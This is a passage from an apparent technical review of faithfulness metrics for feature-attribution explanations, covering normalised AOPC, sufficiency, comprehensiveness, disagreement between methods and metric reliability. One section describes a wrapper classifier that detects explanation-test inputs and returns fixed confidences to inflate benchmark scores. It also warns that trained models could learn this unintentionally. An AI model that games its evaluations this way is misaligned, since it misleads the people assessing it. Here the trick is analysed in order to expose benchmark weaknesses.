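*Normalized AOPC* demonstrates the problem with two linear models, each with four features equal to 1. The broad model has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The narrow model has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both models output 1.0, and the correct attributions are the weights.

Removing the broad model's features from most to least important gives cumulative drops in output of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average to a comprehensiveness of 0.75. Removing them in reverse order gives drops of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, which average to a sufficiency of 0.50. For the narrow model, the same calculation gives a comprehensiveness of 0.90 and a sufficiency of 0.35. Both explanations are exactly right, but the narrow model does better on both measures because it relies on fewer features. That may be a good property in a model, but it isn't evidence that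 an explanation is accurate.

Interactions between features also affect the score. The paper's "or" model is 0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ or x₄), and its "and" model replaces each "or" with "and". In the "or" model, the highest AOPC comes from removing x₁ and x₂ first, which gives drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0. In the "and" model, it comes from removing one feature from each pair first, x₁ and then x₃, which gives drops of 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0.

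| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Narrow | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.625 |
| "Or" | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.417 |
| "And" | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.833 |

The highest AOPC is the best possible comprehensiveness, and the lowest is the best possible sufficiency. The worst possible ranking for the "and" model has higher comprehensiveness than the best possible ranking for the "or" model.

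Real classifiers differ about as much in the highest AOPC they can reach. On Yelp reviews of up to 12 words, this maximum was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. The paper lists eleven studies from leading conferences that compared AOPC across models without accounting for this difference.

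### Normalising by the attainable limits

The proposed remedy is to rescale each score by the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering can reach on the same model and input:

normalised AOPC = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit).

This is the form in the paper's algorithm. The paper's displayed equation instead subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give scores between −1 and 0 and doesn't match the published results. The best score is 1 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0 for normalised sufficiency, and the correct attributions for the broad and narrow models now get these scores. In the running example, where the limits are 0.43 and 0.77, normalised comprehensiveness is 1 for P, 0.94 for R and 0.76 for Q.

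The limits are hard to find. The exact method tries all N! orderings of N features, which is 24 orderings for four features and about 479 million for 12. A program that stored results would need only 2^N model runs, or 4,096 for 12 features, because the drop depends on which features are missing and not on the order in which they were removed. Even so, an exact search is impossible for a review of 100 words.

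For longer texts, the paper adapts the beam search from *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022). Zhou and Shah observed that comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the order of the features, and that each is a sum with one term per depth. An incomplete ordering therefore already has a partial score, so the search can discard unpromising orderings early. With a beam of size B, the algorithm finds the upper limit as follows.

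1. Start with an empty ordering and a total of zero.
2. Extend every ordering in the beam with each feature that it doesn't yet contain.
3. For each extended ordering, mask all of its features, run the model, and add the drop in the output to the ordering's total.
4. Keep the B orderings with the highest totals and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the orderings contain all N features, then divide the highest total by N.

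A second search keeps the lowest totals to find the lower limit. With beam width B and N features, the two searches together need about B·N² model runs, while an ordinary AOPC score needs N. For a beam width of 5 and 100 features, that is about 50,000 runs, which took around a minute for BERT on one A100 GPU. Texts of 512 tokens took about ten minutes each.

A beam that is too narrow can miss the limit. In the "or" model, removing any single feature has no effect, so all four options tie at the first step. If a beam of size 1 happens to remove x₃ first, it will remove x₄ next, because that gives an immediate drop of 0.3. It then ends with an AOPC of 0.40, below the true limit of 0.60.

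The paper recommends doubling the beam size until two doublings in a row barely change the limits. A beam of 5 was enough for four of the five datasets, but AG-News, a collection of news articles, needed 1,000, even though its texts were shorter than the Yelp reviews. The researchers suspect that classifiers trained on AG-News rely on groups of words that have to be removed together, as in the "or" model, but they haven't tested this. A failed search always makes the range too narrow, so a normalised score above 1 or below 0 is a sign that the beam was too small.

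### Which comparisons change

The researchers scored eight attribution methods on twelve classifiers built from BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They ranked the models by raw scores and by normalised scores, compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, and then did the same for the attribution methods. The table gives the results for the longer texts in each dataset.

| Dataset | Models: comprehensiveness | Models: sufficiency | Methods: comprehensiveness | Methods: sufficiency |
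|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising changed the order of attribution methods only slightly, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99, but it often changed the order of models much more. A tau of 0.25 means that only about five in eight pairs of models kept their order.

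For a single input, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, a positive rescaling and shift that depends on the model and the input, but not on the explanation, can't change how explanations rank. Averaging over inputs can still change the order of methods, as it did here, because each input has its own limits.

Suppose the limits are 0.20 and 0.30 on one text and 0.10 and 0.90 on another. Method V scores 0.30 and 0.50, and method W scores 0.20 and 0.62. W has the higher raw average, 0.41 against 0.40. After normalisation, V averages 0.75 and W 0.33, because V produced the best possible ordering on the first text and W produced the worst. The raw average gives little weight to texts with a narrow range of possible scores.

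Normalising is therefore unnecessary for ranking attribution methods on one model and one set of texts, unless the methods' average scores are close. Counting the texts on which each method wins gives the same ranking with or without normalisation, since normalisation can't change the winner on any text. Comparing models does require normalisation, even if they differ only in their random seed, and so does claiming that a particular score is high or low.

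The effect was larger on short texts, probably because models ignore most of the words in long ones. If we add 96 irrelevant words to each model's input, the broad model's best comprehensiveness score rises from 0.75 to 0.990 and the narrow model's from 0.90 to 0.996. The gap almost disappears because the relevant words are already gone at nearly every step of the sweep.

### What normalised scores still inherit from the model

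Normalising gives every model the same best and worst scores but not the same chance level. After normalisation, random orderings average 0.50 on any additive model, 0.33 on the "or" model and 0.67 on the "and" model. A normalised comprehensiveness of 0.5 is therefore better than chance on the "or" model and worse than chance on the "and" model.

The same explanation can also get different normalised scores on different models. In both models, the exact Shapley values are 0.35 each for x₁ and x₂ and 0.15 each for x₃ and x₄, if absent features are set to 0. The table shows the scores for this explanation.

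| Model | Random order | Shapley values: comprehensiveness | Shapley values: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad or narrow | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| "Or" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| "And" | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

SHAP's explanations appear much less faithful for the "and" model than for the "or" model when measured by normalised comprehensiveness alone, but more faithful when measured by sufficiency.

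Chance levels also seem to differ from 0.5 in practice. Zhou and Shah used beam search to look for the orderings with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency on a RoBERTa classifier for film-review sentences. These orderings averaged 0.740 on comprehensiveness and 0.020 on sufficiency, roughly the attainable limits. Random orderings had a comprehensiveness of 0.218, or about 0.28 on the normalised scale. This is close to the chance level for the "or" model, as we might expect if reviewers repeat their verdict.

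This complicates a finding in *Normalized AOPC*. DecompX, an attribution method designed for transformer networks, had a comprehensiveness of 0.63 on a BERT model and 0.29 on a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB and tested on the longer Yelp reviews. Normalising changed the scores to 0.75 and 0.44, so most of the gap remained. The researchers suggest that this RoBERTa model may violate assumptions behind attribution methods, such as independence between features. That is plausible, but different chance levels could also explain part of the gap.

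### When an empty rationale looks sufficient

A model's prediction on an empty input can also distort the scores. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) measured the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of words that people had marked in six datasets. In one, WikiAttack, annotators highlighted personal attacks in comments by Wikipedia editors. A harmless comment contains little or nothing to highlight, so its rationale is usually empty or very short.

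The classifier had learned to answer "no attack" when it received no text. For the comment "makes sense. have a good one", removing every word lowered its confidence by only 0.029. By the usual reading, an empty rationale was therefore almost perfectly sufficient, though its comprehensiveness was 0.

To correct for this, Carton and colleagues normalise both scores by the null difference D, which is the drop when the whole text is removed. Zhao and Aletras later used the same formulas for soft erasure. For an empty rationale, sufficiency equals D, so the normalised sufficiency, 1 − sufficiency/D, is 0, the worst possible score.

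With RoBERTa as the classifier, normalisation greatly lowered the sufficiency of rationales for harmless comments. In FEVER, it gave refuted and supported claims similar comprehensiveness. Removing the evidence had previously seemed to matter more for refuted claims, probably because the model was biased towards one answer. Large differences between classes remained in the Movies and MultiRC datasets.

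Dividing by D requires only one extra model run, but a small D makes the scores unstable, as it does for soft erasure. For the harmless comment above, a rationale that lowered the confidence by 0.01 would get a normalised sufficiency of 0.66, while one that lowered it by 0.02 would get 0.31. The correction also doesn't account for the number of features or their interactions. D is 1 for the broad, narrow, "or" and "and" models, so their scores would stay the same.

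Human rationales stay fixed when the model changes, so they are useful for studying the model's influence on the scores. Carton and colleagues found that the same rationales had worse sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests on five of the six datasets, although RoBERTa was more accurate. During training, RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one pass through the data, but normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept fluctuating on some datasets.

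### Confidence without a change in predictions

Two models that make identical predictions can get different scores because their confidence differs. Suppose a two-class model has a logit of 4 for a complete text, 2 after the top word is removed and 0 for an empty text. The probabilities are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50, so the top word has a comprehensiveness of 0.10. Halving every logit leaves all predictions unchanged but makes the probabilities 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, which raises the word's comprehensiveness to 0.15. Dividing by the null difference widens the gap, giving scores of 0.21 and 0.39.

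For this reason, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, advise against comparing vision models by removing more and more of an image. Instead, they delete one patch at a time and record the drop in the logit for the correct class. The score is Spearman's rho between these drops and the total attribution in each patch. Halving the logits doesn't change the order of the drops, so it can't change the score. To make images with a missing patch familiar to the model, they first fine-tune it on a training set in which half the images have one random patch blanked out. The fine-tuning changed accuracy on complete images by at most 1.3 percentage points.

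The test removes the influence of confidence, but it can't detect features that act only in combination. In the "or" model, deleting any one feature produces a drop of 0, so all the features tie and the correlation is undefined. Occlusion would also get a perfect score if it deleted the same patches, because its attributions are the drops that the test measures.

### Inflating the scores on purpose

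*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows that changing how a model responds to incomplete texts can raise its ERASER scores, even when its behaviour on complete texts stays almost the same. Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

They put a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. The wrapper contains a second model, a case detector, which learns to recognise whether a text is complete, contains only the words from an explanation, or has those words missing. For incomplete texts, it also identifies the class that the explanation was for. The wrapper then does one of three things:

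- It passes a complete text to the original classifier and returns the usual answer.
- If a text contains only the explanation for a class, it reports a confidence of 1 in that class.
- If the explanation for a class is missing, it reports a confidence of 0 in that class.

This raised the comprehensiveness of attention on Movies from 0.18 to 0.89. On BoolQ, it improved comprehensiveness by an average of 0.63 and sufficiency by 0.20. The detector recognised complete texts 99% of the time, so the predictions and explanations were nearly always unchanged.

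On Evidence Inference, wrapping raised the comprehensiveness of even random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65. Attention, gradients and LIME scored between 0.13 and 0.16 without a wrapper, so a leaderboard based on comprehensiveness would rank the wrapped random explanations above all three.

The inflated scores are accurate in the sense that the wrapped system does lose confidence when the explanation is missing. But that response is unrelated to how the system classifies complete texts, which is what people want the explanation to describe. Normalised AOPC probably wouldn't reveal the manipulation either. If the wrapper recognised its own explanations at every depth, their ordering would produce the largest drops and so score near 1.

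Leaderboards are therefore vulnerable if participants can submit their own models. Even if nobody intends to cheat, a model trained to produce good faithfulness scores might learn similar behaviour. The result is much less damaging to comparisons of attribution methods on a fixed model that nobody has tuned for the test, because no method can change how that model responds to incomplete texts. The doubts about out-of-distribution inputs still apply.

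The paper also defeats EVAL-X, a test designed to catch explanations that merely encode the predicted label. EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts and checks whether the evaluator can recover the label from the explanation. The researchers picked the ten words in each review that were most typical of the predicted class in the training data, without checking which words affected the classifier's prediction. The evaluator's accuracy on these words was 83.7%, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass. So training an evaluator on masked texts doesn't prevent people from gaming the score.

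### Pruned language models

Researchers have continued to compare raw scores across models. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (June 2026), Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues studied how pruning a language model affects explanations. Pruning removes parts of the network so that it takes less computation to run. The team removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from each of five Mistral, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. At each stage, they computed LIME and KernelSHAP attributions for 200 texts from each of eight datasets.

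They conclude that pruning often makes explanations less faithful, even when accuracy is stable. Their evidence is raw comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, and the relative change in those scores from the unpruned model. They don't normalise the scores by the limits each model can attain, although two of the researchers also co-wrote *Normalized AOPC*. Dividing by the unpruned model's score doesn't correct for those limits, because they differ for every pruned version.

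The table gives LIME's scores for two cases that are hard to interpret. The task in SST-2 is to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.

| Layers removed | Mistral, BoolQ: accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Llama-2, SST-2: accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.836 | 0.344 | 0.145 | 0.494 | 0.108 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 0.835 | 0.334 | 0.154 | 0.491 | 0.233 | 0.074 |
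| 8 | 0.830 | 0.316 | 0.157 | 0.491 | 0.123 | −0.081 |
| 12 | 0.772 | 0.195 | 0.140 | 0.491 | −0.012 | −0.110 |
| 16 | 0.501 | −0.003 | 0.053 | 0.491 | 0.246 | 0.115 |

With 16 layers removed, Mistral answers only half of the questions correctly. Its explanations look worthless by comprehensiveness but better than before by sufficiency. The sum of the two scores falls from 0.49 to 0.05. In an additive model, this sum depends only on how far the output drops when the whole text is removed, so the pruned model's confidence probably depends very little on the text. That would leave both scores close to zero for any ranking of the words.

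Llama-2's accuracy on SST-2 is the same at every level of pruning shown and slightly worse than guessing, so the model probably gives the same answer to nearly every sentence. Yet comprehensiveness ranges from −0.012 to 0.246, with no obvious relation to the number of layers removed. These changes are hard to attribute to the quality of LIME's explanations.

Tropeano and colleagues recognise part of the problem, suggesting that pruned models may be less confident on average, which would lower both scores. They also found that how well the top-ranked words matched those marked by people stayed fairly stable under pruning, although they had annotations for only 23 texts per dataset. This suggests that the models' responses to missing words may have changed more than the explanations did, but the evidence is not conclusive, because an explanation can match the words people mark without being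 faithful to the model.

Normalising all of these scores would have taken a great deal of computing time. Five models at 17 levels of pruning, with 200 texts from each of eight datasets, make 136,000 combinations of model and text. If each needed as many model runs as a 100-word text does with a beam of 5, and the time per run grew in proportion to model size, the searches would take well over 100,000 GPU hours, compared with just over 6,000 for the whole study. Scoring a random ranking would add only ten model runs per text, five for each measure, and would show how much of each decline would occur with any ranking of the words.

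## When the measures rank explanations differently

Even for a single model, two feature rankings can have the same comprehensiveness while their RBO is no higher than chance. One explanation can also score better on comprehensiveness and another on sufficiency. Such conflicts don't necessarily mean that a ranking is wrong or a measure is faulty.

### From agreement to faithfulness

Some researchers treat agreement with an established attribution method as a test of faithfulness. The test relies on a simple argument:

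1. The established method's ranking is faithful.
2. Only one ranking of the features can be faithful.
3. A method that ranks the features differently is therefore unfaithful.

When features are redundant, more than one ranking can be faithful. In the model 0.9 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.1 × x₃, with all three features present, the rankings 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 are equally faithful because the model treats x₁ and x₂ identically. Both have a full-sweep comprehensiveness of 0.633 and a sufficiency of 0.40. Yet their RBO at p = 0.8 is 0.80, just below the chance level of 0.813 for three features. The ranking 1, 3, 2 has a higher RBO with 1, 2, 3, at 0.92, although its comprehensiveness is only 0.37.

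With more redundancy, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can fail to distinguish between any rankings. If a model outputs 1 whenever at least one of five features is present, all 120 rankings of those features have the same comprehensiveness and the same sufficiency, including pairs in opposite order.

Versions of RBO that allow ties would help if both methods gave x₁ and x₂ exactly the same score, as exact Shapley values do. But LIME and sampled SHAP will usually score one slightly higher by chance.

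A weaker argument is that agreement is evidence of faithfulness, even if it isn't a test. Suppose two methods each have a 60% chance of picking the most important of ten features, and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. If their errors are independent, a feature they both pick is the right one about 95% of the time. If they always make the same errors, agreement leaves the figure at 60%.

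Attribution methods often share errors. Several gradient-based methods share a blind spot where the gradient vanishes, and SHAP runs with a K-Means background agree with each other but not with the full-background result. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) examined a measure that relies directly on consensus. It compares the overall shapes of several sets of explanations and selects the set closest to the others. They point out that if most of the sets are poor, it will probably select a poor one. It can't rank only two sets, because the distance between them is the same for both.

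### Attention compared with five other methods

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) examined how researchers used agreement in the dispute over attention. Jain and Wallace had tested attention by its correlation with other importance scores, and some later papers presented a higher correlation as evidence that they had made attention more faithful.

Neely and colleagues compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP. DeepLIFT scores a feature by how far the network's activations differ from those on a baseline input. The two SHAP approximations are Grad-SHAP, which builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. The researchers used two models, DistilBERT (a small transformer) and a BiLSTM (an older recurrent network). For each of five datasets, they trained three copies of each model and explained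 each copy's predictions on 500 texts. The table gives the range of the mean Kendall's tau across the five datasets, with tau calculated on all the tokens in a text.

| Pair of methods | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and any other method | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0.01 to 0.32 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
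| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.22 to 0.81 |

Methods that share most of their computation agreed with each other most. On every dataset, attention and DeepLIFT agreed more on DistilBERT than the two versions of SHAP did. Rejecting attention because it correlates poorly with other methods would therefore mean rejecting SHAP too, because its two versions correlate poorly with each other.

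Agreement also depended on the type of model and task. The methods agreed much more when the BiLSTM classified single film reviews than when it compared two sentences. With DistilBERT, agreement was low on both tasks.

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating attention by rank correlation. The most direct of their three reasons is that the established methods don't agree among themselves, so it is unreasonable to require attention to agree with them. One of the methods may still be right, but the correlations can't show which.

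Another reason is that explanations can look alike and still have uncorrelated rankings. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", the heatmaps highlighted roughly the same words, but the average tau was 0.01. This is a problem with tau more than with measuring agreement, because tau doesn't give more weight to the important words. Top-k overlap would reduce the problem, but Neely and colleagues say there is no systematic way to choose k for different models and tasks. RBO doesn't use k, but its parameter p still has to be chosen.

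Their most convincing reason is that a model may have several faithful rankings for one input, as with the redundant features above. If two words together signal a contradiction between two sentences, it is hard to say which word is more important.

The 2022 paper's advice on what to do instead is less convincing. An earlier version, *Order in the Court* (2021), recommended diagnostic tests. The 2022 paper mainly recommends having people check whether explanations match their intuitions, with diagnostic tests as a possible addition. An explanation that matches people's intuitions is plausible, but it can still be unfaithful.

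### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed the model instead of the explanation methods. They added a term for disagreement to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement.

Disagreement falls as the correlation between gradients and integrated gradients rises. The correlation is a weighted average of Pearson's coefficient, which uses the raw scores, and Spearman's, which uses the ranks. (The published formula adds the correlation where it should subtract it, presumably by mistake, since minimising that sum would make the explanations disagree.)

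They trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On unseen California housing data, λ = 0.5 raised pairwise rank agreement between gradients and integrated gradients from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56% to 79%, where chance is 50%. On a dataset about electricity prices, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

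Part of the effect comes from the networks becoming closer to linear as λ rose. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so it equals its average along any path, which is what the loss rewards. But weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made networks similarly close to linear and hardly improved agreement, so linearity can't be the whole explanation.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked whether the explanations had become uninformative. They added columns of random numbers to the data, retrained the networks, and counted how often a random column appeared among the five top-ranked features. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate was 11.8% with ordinary training and 9.1% with λ = 0.5, while random scores would have given a rate above 98%. For SmoothGrad on a bank's marketing data, the rate fell from 43.1% to below 1%.

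This is good evidence that the methods hadn't stopped working, but it gives little information about the order of the real features, because an explanation passes the test if it ranks five real features above the random columns in any order.

The gain in agreement also doesn't show that explanations of the original model were faithful, because it was measured on a different model. Schwarzschild and colleagues treat consensus as a sanity check that makes the choice of explanation method matter less, and they don't claim that it makes a model more interpretable. However, the check is less informative once a model has been trained to pass it. The loss was designed to produce high agreement between gradients and integrated gradients, so only methods not included in the loss can provide fresh evidence.

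### Three criteria with three favourites

Faithfulness measures can also conflict with each other, though comprehensiveness and sufficiency do so only when features interact. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* proves a more general result for features divided into groups, such as image patches. Interactions between groups cause the disagreements among explanation methods and among faithfulness metrics, and without them one explanation would be best on every metric. The result must assume a fixed removal operator, because changing the operator can reverse the ranking of two explanations even in an additive model.

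Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity each rank a different explanation of the same output first. Infidelity tests the attribution scores themselves. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs, so lower is better. In the example, each test removes one feature chosen at random.

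The model has four features, and its output is 20 when all are present. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. When only two features are left, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. The table compares three explanations, using each one's top two features as its rationale.

| Explanation | Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
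|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| G | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| H | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

F is the only explanation that gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone, so it has a perfect infidelity score. Features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other. Removing either one lowers the output by at most 2, while removing both lowers it by 19, so H scores best on comprehensiveness. Keeping only features 2 and 3 preserves the most output, so G scores best on sufficiency. F comes last on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

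Adding a feature never lowers the model's output, so the conflict isn't due to a strange model. It can't come from measurement error either, because every number in the table is exact.

### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

To find the source of these conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues divide a faithfulness criterion into three choices: which altered inputs to run the model on (the comparisons), what counts in the explanation's favour on each one (the assessment), and how to combine the assessments into one score (the aggregation). They rewrite eight published criteria in this form, including the five below.

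| Criterion | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the rationale | Drop in the score | None needed |
| Sufficiency | Rationale alone | How little the score drops | None needed |
| AOPC | Inputs without the top features, at several depths | Drop in the score | Average |
| Infidelity | Randomly altered inputs | How closely the attributions predict the drop | Average |
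| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs without a random set of features of fixed size | Drop in the score, paired with the sum of the removed features' attributions | Pearson correlation |

Each rewritten criterion ranks explanations the same way as the original. The scheme shows, for example, that comprehensiveness and AOPC use the same assessment and differ only in their comparisons. It doesn't cover ROAR, which changes the model as well as the input.

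A disagreement between criteria could have three different sources:

- People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. One person may require the explanation to match the model's internal computation, while another cares only about its outputs.
- People may share an idea of faithfulness that is incomplete, and fill in the missing details differently.
- The criteria may be imperfect measurements of the same quantity, like thermometers that give slightly different readings.

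Shanklin and colleagues argue that incomplete specification explains most of the disagreement. In their view, everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour, but a list of important features leaves unclear what "important" means. "These words matter" could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second.

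This argument is more persuasive than their appeal to the scheme. The scheme includes only criteria that use the model's outputs to evaluate an explanation, so it would show a shared standard even if other researchers used a competing one. Some disagreements also clearly come from measurement error, such as taking too few random samples. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of removal operator is a matter of definition or error.

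Averaging comprehensiveness and sufficiency would reduce noise if both were noisy measurements of the same quantity. But if they test different claims, their average may not correspond to any claim that anyone wanted to test.

### Choosing the reasons for a credit denial

Sometimes the purpose of an explanation partly determines the choice. American law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons they were rejected. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for selecting those reasons. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

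The reference profile should probably be close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the applicant was refused rather than approved. An example in the official guidance also compares applicants with others who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The procedure allows such a reference, although the bank's researchers illustrated it with a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

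Interactions are harder to treat. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4 only when they occur together. A missed payment adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice limited to two reasons would list the missed payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

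We can apply comprehensiveness and sufficiency to the possible notices, measuring both in log-odds and replacing removed factors with those of the reference profile.

| Reasons in the notice | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and inquiries | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Credit use and missed payment | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Short history and credit use | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The notice selected using the Shapley values scores better on sufficiency, while the one that names credit use and the missed payment scores better on comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness seems the better guide for an applicant who wants to know what to correct, because it measures how much the application would improve if the named problems disappeared.

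Shanklin and colleagues do not recommend a rule. They point out that ranking factors by their individual effects fails in the opposite case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. Comprehensiveness for the whole notice is less vulnerable to this problem because it corrects both factors at once if the notice names both.

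### Testing the reliability of the metrics

Conflicts like these also occur in experiments. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied methods that psychologists use to check whether a test gives consistent results. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and scored four attribution methods on 10,000 test images. They also scored an edge detector, whose output does not depend on the network.

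They calculated AOPC as they removed 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting from either the most or the least relevant. They also used a metric that correlates each pixel's attribution with the effect of changing that pixel alone. To remove a pixel, they replaced it with either the average colour or a random one.

The two orders of removal gave opposite rankings of the methods. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradients times input or DeepSHAP ranked highest, depending on the replacement colour. When the least relevant were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradients times input came last. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that edge detectors do well on the second test because they give low scores to large blocks of plain colour, which the classifier hardly needs.

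This reversal differs somewhat from the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Sufficiency keeps only the top features, whereas removing the 100 least relevant pixels leaves 924 in place and so tests only the bottom tenth of the ranking. A method can be accurate at one end of the ranking and inaccurate at the other, even in an additive model.

They then used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent the ranking of methods was across images. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings vary as much as they would by chance. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. Psychologists often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

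The methods' average scores over all 10,000 images were very precise, but a low alpha shows that they are a poor guide to which method will do best on the next image. The metric may still be right, because one method may really explain pictures of frogs better and another pictures of ships.

Tomsett and colleagues found that, across images, the correlation between AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first and AOPC with the least relevant removed first was between 0.11 and 0.77, depending on the attribution method. High values are good for the first measure and bad for the second. A positive correlation therefore means that images with good scores on one tend to have bad scores on the other, unless the sign was reversed, which the paper doesn't mention. A likely reason is that the network's confidence in some images falls quickly whichever pixels are removed. They tested only one network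 on one dataset, and they present the results as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

Barr and colleagues found little agreement between metrics on tabular data. In a more controlled test, they started from the correct attributions for a logistic regression (each feature's value times its weight) and shuffled a growing share of them between rows. A good metric should fall steadily as that share grows. A perturbation curve based on the model's performance fell this way, but the prediction gap on important features (PGI), which adds small random noise to the top features and measures the change in output, did not.

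PGI may have failed the test because it measures a different quantity, not because it measures badly. In a linear model, adding noise favours ranking features by weight alone, but the test judged PGI against a ranking by value times weight. This fits the view that many metrics disagree because they define different quantities.

The choice of k also affected PGI. Barr and colleagues compared several baselines for integrated gradients on a spam dataset. One baseline was best for k up to 11, another from 12 to 41, and a third beyond that.

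### Do the metrics prefer real explanations to random ones?

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, asked which metrics can detect a bad explanation. They begin with a sentence from a film review for which two metrics rank four explanation methods differently. Sufficiency ranks LIME last and word omission (a form of occlusion) first. The other metric, the share of words that must be removed to change the prediction, ranks LIME first and word omission last.

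To choose between metrics, they introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. They estimate it by assuming that real attributions are more faithful than random scores, and show that the estimate is off by less than ε if the chance that this assumption is wrong for a given pair is below ε. Zhao and Aletras later used diagnosticity to test soft erasure.

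They tested six metrics on 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two models. The table gives the average diagnosticity over the datasets and the average number of model runs per text.

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with single-word removal | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
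| Share of words removed before the prediction changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Monotonicity measures whether the model's confidence rises as words are added back in order of increasing importance. The last metric does badly because removing one word rarely changes the prediction, so most pairs of explanations get the same score.

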